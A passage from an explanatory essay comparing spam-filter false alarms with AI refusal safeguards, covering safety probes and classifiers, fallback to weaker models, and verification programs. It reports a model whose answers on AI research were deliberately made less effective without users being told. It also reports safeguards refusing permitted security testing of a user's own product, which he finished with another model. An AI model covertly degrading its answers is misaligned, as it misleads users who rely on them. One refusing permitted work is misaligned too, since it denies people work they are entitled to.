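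These experiments used small models and studied the models' own refusals rather than separate detectors. But probes can also learn to flag harmless phrasing that appears in harmful examples, as happened with the probes that flagged questions about making bread. Matched harmless examples should help a probe for the same reason they helped the language model. Anthropic took a similar approach when it wrote detailed exceptions for harmless uses into the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally blocks harmful requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses.

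### From the spam folder to the refused request

Mail providers made false alarms less harmful as well as less frequent. They usually put suspected spam in a folder instead of deleting it, so the recipient can find a missing message and mark it as legitimate. A mistake is often easy to undo, although searching the folder takes time and a recipient who isn't expecting a message may never look for it.

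Recipients' corrections also improved the filter. The half-million messages that Lowd and Meek used came from Hotmail users who had volunteered to label some of their mail. Because few of them had labelled enough to train a personal filter, Lowd and Meek pooled the labels, which meant that one person's corrections could help filter a stranger's mail. They tested the result on mail that other people had received.

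Lowd and Meek considered the filters' raw error rates meaningless because some of the labels were wrong, so they reported only comparisons between filters. Published figures can also leave out the error that matters most to a recipient. Google's 99.9% figure, for example, doesn't include the legitimate mail its filters misplace.

A refused user has no equivalent of a spam folder to check, because the model usually hasn't written the answer. They can rephrase the request or complain, but an AI company can't rely on complaints the way a mail provider relies on recipients' corrections. The spam filter protects those recipients, so they normally have no reason to mark spam as legitimate, whereas someone who wanted a dangerous answer has good reason to call the refusal a mistake. The company therefore has to decide for itself whether the request was harmless before using a complaint as a training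 example.

The nearest equivalent to the spam folder is an answer from a weaker model. When Fable 5 was new, its safeguards passed flagged questions to Claude Opus 4.8. If a weaker answer is a tenth as bad for a harmless user as no answer, the company can raise ten times as many false alarms and do the same total harm. This helps explain how Anthropic could launch the model with such strict safeguards. The weaker answer is still little help to a biologist who chose Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 wasn't good enough.

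Users can respond to a false alarm only if they know about it. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with another restriction, on help with advanced AI research, that was "not visible to the user". The model still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made its answers less effective. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A researcher whose harmless request was affected would have had no reason to rephrase it or try another model, and might have relied on the poor answer. Similarly, a mail filter that secretly rewrites a message is worse for the recipient than one that moves it to a folder.

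Anthropic has verification programs for people whose legitimate work looks dangerous. Its Cyber Verification Program covers security work, and its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved users access to some Anthropic models with looser biology safeguards. Better text analysis can't replace these checks, because anyone can claim in a prompt to be an authorised defender.

But verification also burdens users. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a product engineer, describes asking Claude Code to find security problems in a product he was responsible for. Claude Code found one that took a single line to fix before the safeguards stopped the work. To get an exemption, he would have had to send identity documents, wait several business days and give up any special limits on how long Anthropic keeps his data, with no guarantee of approval.

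The engineer's case is a single account, and he doesn't name the Claude model involved. But he had apparently asked for something Anthropic's usage policy permits. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, points out that the policy explicitly allows people to test systems they own, and that a block doesn't in itself mean a user has broken the rules. The engineer finished the job with an open-weight model, GLM 5.3.
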